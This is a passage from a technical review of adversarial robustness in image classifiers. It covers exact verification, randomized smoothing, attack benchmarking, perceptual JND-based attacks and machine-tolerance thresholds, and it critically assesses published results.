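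If A and B are false and C is true, the inner sum is 0 and so is y. In every other case the sum is at least 1, the ReLU returns 0, and y is 1. The network adds up the y values of all n clauses, and the total is n only if every clause is true. Inputs to a network can take values between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues add more ReLUs to rule out everything except values very close to 0 or 1. An algorithm that could quickly verify any ReLU network could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

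NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual cases are much easier. The annual competition for neural network verifiers includes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, encoded as ReLU networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 13 competing tools solved all 100.

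### How far attacks lie above proven minima

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used the Reluplex verifier to check Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their handwritten-digit classifier had fewer than 100 hidden units. For each of ten images, they targeted all nine wrong labels separately, which gave 90 searches. The attack supplied the first upper bound on the minimum distance, and the lower bound started at zero. They bisected the interval until the bounds were within 0.001 of each other, using Reluplex at each step to determine whether any image within the midpoint distance got the target label.

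In L-infinity, 38 of the 90 searches finished. On these, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the average proven minimum was 0.038. The average improvement per search was 11.6%, but in many cases the nearest adversarial image was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. In those cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction, as it does in the one-input network above. Random starting points did not help much, but when the starting point was moved a small step towards the proven minimum, the same attack found it.

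The 12% figure can't be used to correct other results, because it comes from one tiny network and leaves out the 52 searches that ran out of time. The researchers also measured only L-infinity and L1 distances, not L2, the distance for which Carlini and Wagner designed the attack.

Proven minima can also show whether a defence works. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial images, raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165 across the 35 cases where the search finished for both the ordinary and the trained network. With an attack alone, a larger distance might only have meant that the trained network was harder to search. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the nearest adversarial image was closer after adversarial training.

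Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact verification two to three orders of magnitude faster. They describe a ReLU with input x and output y by four inequalities and a switch a, which must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

Here l and u are the lowest and highest values that x can take. When a = 0, the inequalities force y to be 0, and when a = 1, they force y to equal x. Standard optimisation software can then minimise the distance directly.

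Most units need no switch, because they are always on or always off within a small radius around the image. Only the remaining units, whose state is uncertain, make the problem hard. Tjeng and colleagues tested two networks that each had 4,804 ReLUs. One had 121 uncertain units on average and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. Their largest network had more than 100,000 ReLUs, and the solver reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the images.

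They also measured how often projected gradient descent misses adversarial images that exist. One digit classifier mislabelled 26.1% of the unaltered test images. With L-infinity changes of up to 0.4, the attack raised the error to 39.2%, but the verifier found enough adversarial images to raise it to 49.0%. The attack therefore failed on about 43% of the correctly labelled images that had an adversarial image within the limit. For a network of the same design with a limit of 0.1, it failed on about 11%. It failed most often when the distance to the nearest adversarial image was close to the limit.

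Fast lower bounds can be just as far from the true minimum. Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact minima with lower bounds from several methods. Like interval arithmetic, these methods allow for combinations of values that cannot occur. Under the L-infinity norm, the best of these bounds was less than half the true minimum, even on small networks.

### Certified radii from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound for networks of any size, but it changes the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose that label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

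R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed label. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a point.

With σ = 0.5 (for pixel values from 0 to 1), p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, their standard normal quantiles are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 · 2.56, or 0.64. A perturbation of L2 size d shifts every noisy copy by d, which in the worst case lowers the top label's share to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5). At d = 0.3 the top label still has at least 75% of the copies, but at d = 0.64 it could have only 50%, and another label could tie with it. No larger L2 radius can be guaranteed from these two probabilities alone.

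In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which first draws some noisy copies to find the most common label, then draws more to compute a lower bound on that label's probability at a chosen confidence level. The certificate therefore has a small, known chance of being wrong. Certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies, according to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023).

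*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) states explicitly that the certified radius is a lower bound on the flip distance of the smoothed classifier, not of the network inside it. Smoothing Inception v3 therefore would not show how close the JND images came to Inception v3's own flip distances.

### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

The main track of the verification competition grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026. The table gives the best result by any one tool in 2026 on three sets of image classifiers. A tool solves a task by proving that the label cannot change or by finding an image that changes it.

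| Networks | Parameters | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| One residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |

VGG16's result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of its tasks allow changes to only one or a few pixels. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tasks are harder than average because the organisers of those benchmarks removed the images that a simple method could verify. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters.

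Even the best verification tools can fail on networks trained to be easy to verify. For a 2026 competition benchmark, Kaulen trained six such networks and gave α,β-CROWN, which later won the competition, 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks. It ran out of time on 5% of the tasks overall and on 14% for the worst network. That network labels 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 60% of the images safe against L-infinity changes of two grey levels.

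Each of these tasks covers a single radius, so finding a flip distance would take a series of tasks. Verifiers also have bugs, and in the main track eight of the 13 tools returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Computing exact flip distances over whole photographs is still impractical for an undefended network such as Inception v3.

### Taking the best of many attacks

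Without a proof, the best alternative is to combine attacks, as Scionis and colleagues do. For each image, they take the smallest distance that any attack in their pool finds. They call this the attack frontier, an idea from AttackBench. It is still an upper bound on the true minimum, but it is at least as tight as the bound from any single attack in the pool. Here are made-up L2 distances for five images that a model labels correctly.

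| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The robustness-perturbation curve describes the model by giving, for each perturbation limit ε, the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. For the frontier, the curve starts at 100%, drops to 80% at 0.2, 60% at 0.3, 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 0.6, and reaches zero at 0.9. If the model had mislabelled some of the original images, the curve would start lower. The area under the curve is 0.5, the mean of the five distances. The average distances that Akan and colleagues report are also areas under such curves, although they do not draw the curves.

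If we flip the curve to show the share of labels that have changed, it resembles a human observer's psychometric function. It rises with the size of the perturbation, and with thousands of images it may well be S-shaped. We can read a threshold from it, such as the perturbation size of 0.5, at which most of the five labels have changed.

The model's curve only partly resembles a psychometric function, because their slopes have different sources. A psychometric function can describe one observer looking at one photograph, since the same person answers differently from trial to trial. An ordinary classifier gives the same label every time, so its curve for one photograph is a single step, and the slope in the model's curve comes entirely from differences between photographs. A smoothed classifier is closer to the human case, because the share of noisy copies of a single image that get the right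 label can change gradually.

In a human threshold experiment, the experimenter chooses a distortion and varies its strength, whereas an attack searches for the most damaging perturbation of each image. A classifier's accuracy can therefore fall to zero, well below guessing, while an observer who can't see the distortion in a two-choice test is still right half the time. Too few trials can make a human threshold too high or too low, but a weak attack can only make the model look more robust than it is.

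### How close the pool comes to its own best

To score a single attack against the frontier, Scionis and colleagues use AttackBench's optimality index:

index = (ρ₀ · ε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρ₀ · ε₀ − area for the frontier)

where ρ₀ is the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ the limit at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. Areas count only up to ε₀. In the example, ρ₀ is 1 and ε₀ is 0.9. Attack A has an area of 0.56, so its index is 0.34/0.40, or 0.85. Attack B scores 0.90, although its average distance is larger than A's, because the index treats its 1.1 on the last image as 0.9.

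Scionis and colleagues used 17 defended models to choose combinations of attacks, then tested the combinations on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. They compared the results with those of AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that is the standard test at a single limit on perturbation size. They counted each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. In L2, the combination with 4,000 queries per image matched or exceeded AutoAttack's index on 12 of the 13 models. In L1, the combination did so on eight models with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. In L-infinity, it did so on ten models with 12,000 queries.

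The margins are mostly small. In L2, the combinations' average index was 98.8% with 4,000 queries and 99.6% with 12,000. AutoAttack was also at a disadvantage because it doesn't report distances, so the researchers had to run it at ten perturbation limits per model and interpolate linearly between the results. At the single L-infinity limit it normally uses, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average than the combination with 12,000 queries.

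An index of 99.6% also means only that a result is close to the best in the pool, which may not be close to the flip distance. Every attack in the pool follows gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the index may misjudge defences that hide or distort gradients. Carlini and colleagues' checks of searches with Reluplex show how a whole family of attacks could miss the same nearby image.

Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, since more queries can only lower the new defence's curve further. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it does not prove that the new defence is worse, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it more. A proof would need a lower bound for the established defence that exceeds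 the upper bound for the new one.

### Rankings that change with the limit

Even with exact flip distances, the ranking of two models can depend on the perturbation limit. If a second model changed its label at exactly 0.4 on each of the five images, it would keep all five labels with a limit of 0.35, while the first model would keep three. With a limit of 0.55, the second model would keep none and the first would keep two.

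The ranking of real models also changes with the perturbation limit. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at ten different L2 limits, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Some of this movement is expected, because a ranking at a very small limit is almost a ranking by ordinary accuracy. But they also found pairs of models whose order reverses beyond the usual limit, which a test at that limit alone would miss.

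They propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve instead. This avoids having to choose a limit, but it can favour a model that is very robust on a few images over one that is moderately robust on all of them. In the example, the first model ranks higher, with an average of 0.5 against 0.4, although two of its labels change at 0.3 or less. The ranking still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first by area in L-infinity came sixteenth in L2.

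## Two other uses of the term: noise hidden from people, and distortion a machine tolerates

Norms measure the size of a change regardless of the image, but people notice noise much sooner in smooth areas than in textured ones. Some researchers therefore use the human JND to decide where to put adversarial noise. Others use the term JND for the largest distortion that leaves a machine's output unchanged. Both quantities differ from Akan and colleagues' first flip, the point in a series of distortions where the label becomes incorrect.

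### A map of what people can see

Engineers who compress images need to know how much each pixel can change before anyone notices. They estimate this with a JND map, which gives every pixel its own threshold. *Towards Top-Down Just Noticeable Difference Estimation of Natural Images* (2021) defines the threshold as the largest change in intensity that a typical person cannot perceive. This is just below the usual JND, which is the smallest change a person can perceive.

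Nobody measures these thresholds on the picture itself. A formula predicts them, mainly from two effects. Luminance masking makes the threshold depend on how bright the surroundings are. *GreedyFool* (2020), an attack that uses a JND map, calculates it in grey levels as

T(I) = 17 · (1 − √(I/127)) + 3 for I up to 127

T(I) = (3/128) · (I − 127) + 3 for I above 127

where I is the highest brightness among the pixel and its eight neighbours. (Other versions use the average.) The threshold is 20 grey levels on black, 11.5 at a brightness of 32, 3 at 127 and 6 on white. From 127 upwards it stays at about 2.4% of the background, as Weber's law predicts. In darker regions the proportion rises steeply, which fits the law's breakdown in dim light.

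Noise is harder to see among fine detail, an effect called texture masking. *Active Image Indexing* (2022) estimates detail from how steeply the brightness changes around each pixel, and raises the threshold where the change is steeper. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses a similar map of thresholds to hide watermarks, and also accounts for the eye being less sensitive to shifts in blue than in red or green.

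One way to combine the luminance and texture thresholds is to take the larger. Another common formula adds them and subtracts a fraction of the smaller, because the two effects overlap. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) sets that fraction at 0.3. With a luminance threshold of 5 and a texture threshold of 10, the first method gives 10 and the second gives 5 + 10 − 0.3 · 5 = 13.5.

### AdvJND: moving the noise into textured regions

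Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *AdvJND*, added a JND map to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They cite the 2020 paper by Akan and colleagues and point out that their own threshold describes human vision instead of the machine's response. Instead of changing every pixel value by the same amount, ε, AdvJND keeps the direction of each change but sets its size in four steps:

1. Compute the JND map for each colour channel, taking the larger of the luminance and texture thresholds.
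2. Square every threshold, which widens the gap between textured and smooth regions.
3. Multiply all the squares by one constant, so that the largest equals ε.
4. Wherever the result is below ε/2, cut it to a quarter.

The table shows four made-up pixels from one image, with ε at 20 grey levels.

| Where the pixel lies | Human threshold | After squaring and rescaling | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|
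| Smooth wall | 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Light texture | 10 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Dense texture | 15 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Densest texture | 20 | 20 | 20 |

FGSM would change all four pixels by 20. AdvJND barely changes the wall, and its last step removes most of the noise from any pixel whose threshold is below about 71% of the highest threshold in the image.

But the rescaling discards the thresholds' actual values. If ε rises to 51 grey levels, the pixel in the densest texture changes by 51, although its threshold is only 20. The map therefore determines where the noise goes but doesn't keep it invisible.

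Zhang and colleagues rescale because the squared thresholds were around 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale, which they considered too small for a successful attack. The values are that small largely because they are squared. A threshold of 8 grey levels is 0.031 on that scale, and its square is 0.001. Since 8 grey levels is a common limit for L-infinity attacks, noise within the unsquared thresholds might have been strong enough.

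The repeated version of AdvJND has another weakness. As printed, it recomputes the map from the altered image in every round, so it treats noise from earlier rounds as texture and allows more noise in later ones. Computing the map once from the original photograph would avoid this.

The next table gives the share of images that each network mislabelled at ε = 0.2, or 51 grey levels. Zhang and colleagues call this the success rate, but it includes images that the network already mislabelled without an attack.

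| Attack | FashionMNIST, LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | MiniImageNet, Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| FGSM, one step | 87.1% | 91.0% | 56.4% |
| FGSM with JND map | 70.5% | 90.8% | 41.5% |
| FGSM, repeated | 94.3% | 92.5% | 98.7% |
| Repeated FGSM with JND map | 83.4% | 92.5% | 97.6% |

When the attack takes repeated steps, the map barely weakens it on CIFAR-10 and MiniImageNet, a small set of ImageNet photographs. The map weakens it more on FashionMNIST, whose pictures of clothing have plain backgrounds and few textured areas where noise can be hidden.

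There is much less evidence on image quality. Zhang and colleagues give no PSNR or SSIM scores and did not test viewers. They show sample images and plot the directions of their edges, which stay closer to the original when the attack uses the map. In their judgement, repeated FGSM with the map at ε = 0.2 looks about as good as it does without the map at ε = 0.01, and fools the network more often. They do not separate the benefit of moving the noise from that of reducing it. In the example with four pixels, the average change falls from 20 grey levels to about 8, which would make an image look better even if the noise were placed at random. A fairer comparison would give both attacks the same total noise.

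They also compared the repeated version with DeepFool on MiniImageNet. At ε = 0.08, the repeated version succeeded on 97.45% of images and took 0.7 seconds per image, while DeepFool succeeded on 96.36% and took 1.41 seconds. The two sets of images looked similar to the researchers.

AdvJND also puts some of its noise where people may notice it. On a picture of trousers, most of the noise lies along the outline, and noise along a clean outline is usually easier to see than noise in a texture such as gravel. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Face Recognition System* (2022) reports that newer JND models separate edges from textures.

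### Perceptual attacks in 2025 and 2026

Some recent attacks still use models of human sensitivity. *SEGA* (2025) attacks models that rate image quality, and it removes noise from places where a JND map indicates that people would easily notice it. *IAP* (2025) hides an adversarial patch by adding to its loss a distance that weights changes more heavily where the eye is more sensitive.

*Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) instead directs noise to the pixels that matter most to the model. On CIFAR-10, the method changed each value by an average of 3.9 grey levels, close to the 4.0 of a standard gradient attack. But its images were less like the originals, with an SSIM of 0.955 against 0.981. The pixels that matter most to a classifier are evidently not the ones where people are least likely to see a change.

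LPIPS, a common measure of image quality in this work, compares how a trained network responds internally to two images. A lower score means a closer match. *VeilLens* (2026) tested two attacks with the same L-infinity limit of 8 grey levels. One changed 99.3% of the pixels and had 7.7 times the LPIPS of the other, which changed 61.3%. According to *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), combining several norm-limited attacks with SSIM or LPIPS produces better-looking images even under the same norm limit.

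Other attacks use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *ScoreAdv* (2025) pushes each step towards a wrong label and sets no norm limit, on the grounds that norms measure perceived similarity poorly. *AdvAD* (2025) also uses diffusion but keeps the perturbation small. The largest change in each image averaged about 3.6 grey levels, and the attack fooled the networks almost 99.9% of the time. Attacks without norm limits may also recolour a wall or an object. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks on 346 people, and none of the six produced imperceptible changes.

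A good LPIPS score is therefore weak evidence that a change is invisible. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, describes LPIPS as closer to human perception than traditional measures. But *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) treats a lower score only as less measured distortion and draws no conclusion about what people can see. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures because the measures can disagree and an attacker can optimise an image to score well on any one of them.

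### The largest distortion that leaves the output unchanged

A JND map for people says how much distortion a viewer will not see. Engineers who compress images for machines want the equivalent for a classifier or detector. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Token Compression in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a formula that covers both:

Δ* = arg max M(Δ) subject to D(r(x), r(x + Δ)) ≤ ε

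Here x is the input, Δ is the change and M(Δ) is its size. The receiver's response is r, which can be a person's perception, a classifier's output or a robot's action. D measures the difference between two responses, and ε is the largest acceptable difference.

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label, while this formula specifies the largest change that preserves it. The two sizes would be nearly equal if the decision boundary were equally far in every direction, but it rarely is. The two-input classifier from the comparison of attacks has the score s = 3a + 4b − 5. At the point (2, 1), the score is 5 and the flip distance is 1. The changes (4, −3) and (40, −30), with lengths 5 and 50, both leave the score at 5, so there is no largest tolerated change unless the inputs are limited.

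A tolerance threshold is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the kind of distortion. Every change smaller than the flip distance, here 1, is harmless, but the formula gives the size of the largest single harmless change, which can be far greater.

### DMV-JND: a network that makes tolerable noise

In *Just Noticeable Difference for Deep Machine Vision* (2021), Jin, Zhang and colleagues looked for such long, harmless changes to CIFAR-10 images. They call the result DMV-JND, for deep machine vision. They trained a network to take an image x and produce a noise image e of the same size. They add e to x, and four classifiers with fixed weights (AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) then label the sum.

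The noise should be as large as possible without changing any classifier's label. Jin and colleagues first wrote this as a loss to minimise:

Σₙ CE(Cₙ(x + e), Cₙ(x)) + γ / |e|

CE is the cross-entropy, Cₙ is the nth classifier, and γ is the weight on making the noise large. The target is the label that the classifier gave the undistorted image, even if that label is wrong. Misclassified images can therefore have a DMV-JND, whereas the first-flip definition excludes them.

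This loss gave too little control over the noise, so the researchers kept the cross-entropy and replaced the second term with two others. Both use an attention map that rates each region from 0 to 1 by how much it contributes to the label. One term sets a target for the average amount of noise, N, equal to one minus the average of the map. If the actual average is N₀, the term is

ln[(N² + N₀²) / (2 · N · N₀)]

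apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It is zero when N₀ equals N. With N at 0.6, it is 0.22 for N₀ = 0.3, and also 0.22 for N₀ = 1.2, so it penalises too much noise as well as too little. The final training procedure therefore aims for a preset amount of noise instead of the maximum. The classifiers might have tolerated more.

The other term is meant to keep noise away from the important regions. It sums the noise, weighting each pixel by the softmax of the attention map. The map's values lie between 0 and 1, so the most important pixel gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the least important one, which is a fairly weak preference.

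The noise that came out of this training was enormous. The distorted images had an average PSNR of 9.56 decibels, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 85 grey levels, or a third of the brightness range. By comparison, Jin and colleagues put the tolerance in models of human vision at 25 to 35 decibels, or roughly 4.5 to 14 grey levels. (They add the noise to the image without clamping the result, so some of it may lie outside the range that an image file can hold.)

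On the 50,000 training images, all four classifiers kept all their labels. On the 10,000 test images, they kept 92.18% on average, with little difference between them. The same amount of white noise, which is random and unrelated to the picture, left only 15.5% of the labels unchanged on the training images. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

The test result better shows how well the method predicts tolerance, because the noise generator had not trained on those images. For almost 8% of the labels, the predicted noise was more than the classifier could tolerate.

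It is also unclear whether the classifiers only tolerate the noise or are helped by it. The cross-entropy term rewards noise that raises the score for the original label, just as a targeted attack raises the score for a wrong one. If the generator learned to add a pattern that the classifiers associate with cars, they could label the distorted image "car" even if little of the original car remained. The comparison with white noise does not rule this out. A simple test would be to add the noise made for a car to a photograph of a frog, or to a plain grey image, and check whether the label becomes "car". The researchers do not report such a test.

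### Eight weaker copies of the same noise

If people cannot see a distortion, they should not see a weaker version of it either. Jin and colleagues tested whether a distortion that leaves a label unchanged in their four classifiers also does so when weakened. They multiplied each noise image by 8/9, 7/9 and so on down to 1/9, added each weaker copy to its original image and classified the result. No labels changed, and the researchers concluded that the classifiers tolerate any change below the DMV-JND.

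The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. It used only the training images, and the eight weaker copies of each noise image all lie on one straight line between the original and the fully distorted version. Other changes can be smaller at every pixel and still alter the label. In the two-input classifier, the change (4, −3) and all its weaker copies leave the score at 5. The change (−1, −1) is smaller in both inputs but lowers the score to −2, which makes the label wrong.

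Jin and colleagues suggest compressing images by rounding pixel values in steps twice as large as the DMV-JND, so that no rounding error exceeds it. But rounding errors can have either sign, and the experiment tested only the signs that the generator chose. Small errors with a different combination of signs could together change the label.

*Perceptual Video Coding for Machines via Satisfied Machine Ratio Modeling* (2022) also objects that the method covers only one task and four old-fashioned classifiers. It describes an earlier measure, just recognizable distortion, which is the strongest compression at which a machine's recognition still works. This threshold is easier to interpret because it applies to a specific kind of distortion, but the result for one compression method may not hold for another.

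### FeatJND: tolerance inside the network

*Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to features, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. A camera might compute the features and send them to a server that runs the rest of the network. Rounding the features saves bandwidth, so engineers would like to know how coarsely the camera can round them.

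The researchers split each network at a fixed point. If f stands for the features there and h for the rest of the network, the problem is to find the largest change δ that meets a condition on performance:

maximise M(δ) subject to Pr[P(h(f)) − P(h(f + δ)) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − ρ

P is performance on the task, ε is the largest acceptable drop, and ρ is the share of cases in which a bigger drop is allowed. For example, if ε is 0.01 and ρ is 0.05, performance could fall by more than one percentage point in at most 5% of cases.

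This condition is hard to optimise, so Zhao and colleagues train a small network G to predict δ from the features. They minimise

λ · D(f + G(f), f) − ‖G(f)‖₂

where D is the difference between the outputs before and after the change. The first part keeps the outputs similar, and the second makes the change large. For classifiers, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Unlike the cross-entropy in DMV-JND, it also penalises noise that makes the classifier more confident of its original label.

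However, the weight λ replaces ε and ρ in the formula that G learns from, and a larger λ would produce a smaller δ. The researchers set λ to 50 for classification and 200 for the other tasks, to bring the two parts of the loss to a similar scale. The resulting threshold therefore depends on λ as well as on the network studied.

The researchers tested six ImageNet classifiers and six networks that detect objects and trace their outlines. They measured the size of a change as a proportion of the original, ‖δ‖/‖f‖, similar to the Weber fraction. In every task and network, random Gaussian noise reduced performance more than FeatJND's changes of the same size. When the researchers scaled the predicted change up or down, most models stayed stable up to its full size and got worse beyond it. For each image, the scaled changes all lie along one direction, like the eight weaker copies in the DMV-JND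 experiment.

The rounding experiment is more informative. Zhao and colleagues gave each position in the feature map its own step size, larger where the predicted tolerance was larger, and rounded each feature to the nearest multiple of its step. A feature of 1.3 becomes 1.5 with a step of 0.5, and 2 with a step of 2. For comparison, they shuffled the same step sizes randomly among the positions, which kept the overall noise level the same. For the highest noise levels they tested, the table gives accuracy for classification and mean average precision, a standard combined score, for detection and outlining.

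| Task and network | Steps set by FeatJND | Same steps, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, Swin-T | 65.0% | 43.9% |
| Classification, Swin-S | 81.0% | 58.3% |
| Classification, Swin-B | 69.9% | 33.4% |
| Detection, PVTv2-b3 | 45.4% | 25.6% |
| Outlining objects, PVTv2-b3 | 41.0% | 22.6% |

The gap was smaller at lower noise levels. For Swin-S, it was about 4 percentage points at the lowest level, compared with 23 at the highest.

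The rounding errors depend on the features and do not copy the signs of δ, so these results suggest that FeatJND finds positions that tolerate errors more generally. But the scores describe average performance with ordinary rounding, and nobody searched for the most damaging errors that would fit within the same steps.

### Why tolerance depends on direction

Akan and colleagues reported that the label first changed at an average L2 distance of 0.21 on CIFAR-10. The DMV-JND noise has an L2 norm of about 18.4 on the same scale, about 88 times as large, yet it changed no labels on the training images. The experiments used different networks, but both results could easily hold for the same one.

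For a linear classifier with a flip distance of 1, the distance to the boundary depends only on the angle from the shortest route:

| Angle from the shortest route | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 60° | 2 |
| 80° | 5.8 |
| 89° | 57 |
| 90° or more | never reaches it |

A real network's boundary is curved and has more than one wrong label behind it, but the angle between an image change and the boundary still matters. An invisible change can reach the boundary by heading straight towards it, while a change that ruins the picture can fail to reach it by running alongside it or away from it.

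The result with white noise fits this explanation. Noise with an L2 norm of 18.4, spread randomly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, typically moves the image about 0.33 along any one direction, including the shortest route to the boundary. An average first flip needs only 0.21, and a change to any of the nine wrong labels counts, so it is unsurprising that white noise changed most labels. The DMV-JND noise must mostly lie outside the directions that lead to a wrong label.

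### When too much tolerance is an error

A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is useless, even though it tolerates any distortion and has an infinite flip distance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call the general problem excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). A classifier is too invariant if its output stays the same when people would give the image a new label. The opposite fault is excessive sensitivity, where the label changes although the content has not.

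The same image can show either error, depending on which image it was made from. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a dog "parrot". The classifier was too sensitive if the picture is a slightly altered version of a dog picture it had labelled correctly, and too invariant if someone made the picture by turning a correctly labelled parrot into a dog.

Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated excessive invariance with a network that can run backwards from its outputs to an image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of its outputs are the raw class scores. The others contain the rest of the information about the image and do not affect the label. The researchers combined one photograph's class scores with another's remaining outputs and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same class scores as the first.

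This network mislabelled 29.5% of ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 28.7% for the widely used VGG19, so it was not an unusually poor classifier. The researchers also got about the same result on ResNet-152, which cannot run backwards, by using gradients to match the scores.

They blame the cross-entropy loss, which does little to make a network learn more about an object once a few features are enough to identify it. To test this, they added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, and its position revealed the correct class. A standard network learned to label the training images without error. When they removed the pixel from new images, the network mislabelled 73.8% of them, even though the digits were still legible. It had come to depend heavily on the pixel and had learned too little about the digits' shapes.

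Adding a loss term that discourages the network from leaving information about the class in its unused outputs reduced the problem. In the same test, it lowered the reversible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%.

Defences against small perturbations can make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist norm-limited attacks were more vulnerable to changes of content than undefended ones. For example, suppose the input is a single number x, people see a cat whenever x is below 1 and a dog whenever it is above 1, and a training image of a cat has x = 0.7. If the defence requires the label to stay the same within a distance of 0.5, the classifier must answer "cat" up to 1.2, and so mislabels every dog between 1 and 1.2.

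A smaller limit of 0.3 would avoid the error here, but the right limit differs between images and directions, and a norm-based defence usually applies the same one to all of them. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that the two kinds of error trade off against each other. Even with a proof of robustness, if the certified radius extends past the point where the true class changes, the label is guaranteed to stay the same when it should change.

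The trade-off may be less severe if training covers both errors. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of adversarial image when a network trains on them at the same time, and recommends this over training on one kind after the other. But the training images need reliable labels. The algorithm earlier researchers used to change the content of digits did not always assign the correct new label, so the 2023 study used human labels.

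## Noticing a difference versus changing a label

Excessive invariance is an error of categorisation, because the classifier keeps a label that people would change. But people can notice a difference without changing the label, which is the main objection to calling the classifier's first label change a just noticeable difference. For example, someone who watches a photograph of a dog get darker can see the change and still call it a dog.

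### Comparing two images and naming one

In a two-choice test, the observer compares two pictures, whereas a classifier labels a single picture. In the three-pixel example, the score for "cat" dropped at the first step, three steps before the label changed, so anyone who compared the scores could already have told the distorted image from the original.

The flip distance also depends on where the image starts. For the image (100, 150, 200), the raw score for "cat" leads by 1 and the decision boundary is 4 away. If the third pixel is 240 instead, "cat" leads by 9 and the boundary is 36 away. The classifier responds equally strongly to change in both places, since each unit of movement towards the boundary lowers the lead by 0.25, but the second flip distance is nine times the first.

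Researchers who test models with psychophysical methods treat a model's category boundary as separate from its ability to distinguish stimuli. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen and Gemma 3, two models that accept images as well as text, judged whether shapes were angular or round. On the study's shape scale, the answer switched at 0.73 for Qwen and at 0.38 for Gemma 3. The researchers therefore measured each stimulus from the model's own switching point, so that a difference in the models' boundaries would not be mistaken for a difference in how well they distinguish shapes.

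Undetectable differences can also add up, as *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) points out. An observer with a JND of 3 grey levels cannot reliably tell a patch of 100 from one of 102, or 102 from 104, but can tell 100 from 104. But if the first patch has the same label as the second, and the second has the same label as the third, the first and third must also share a label.

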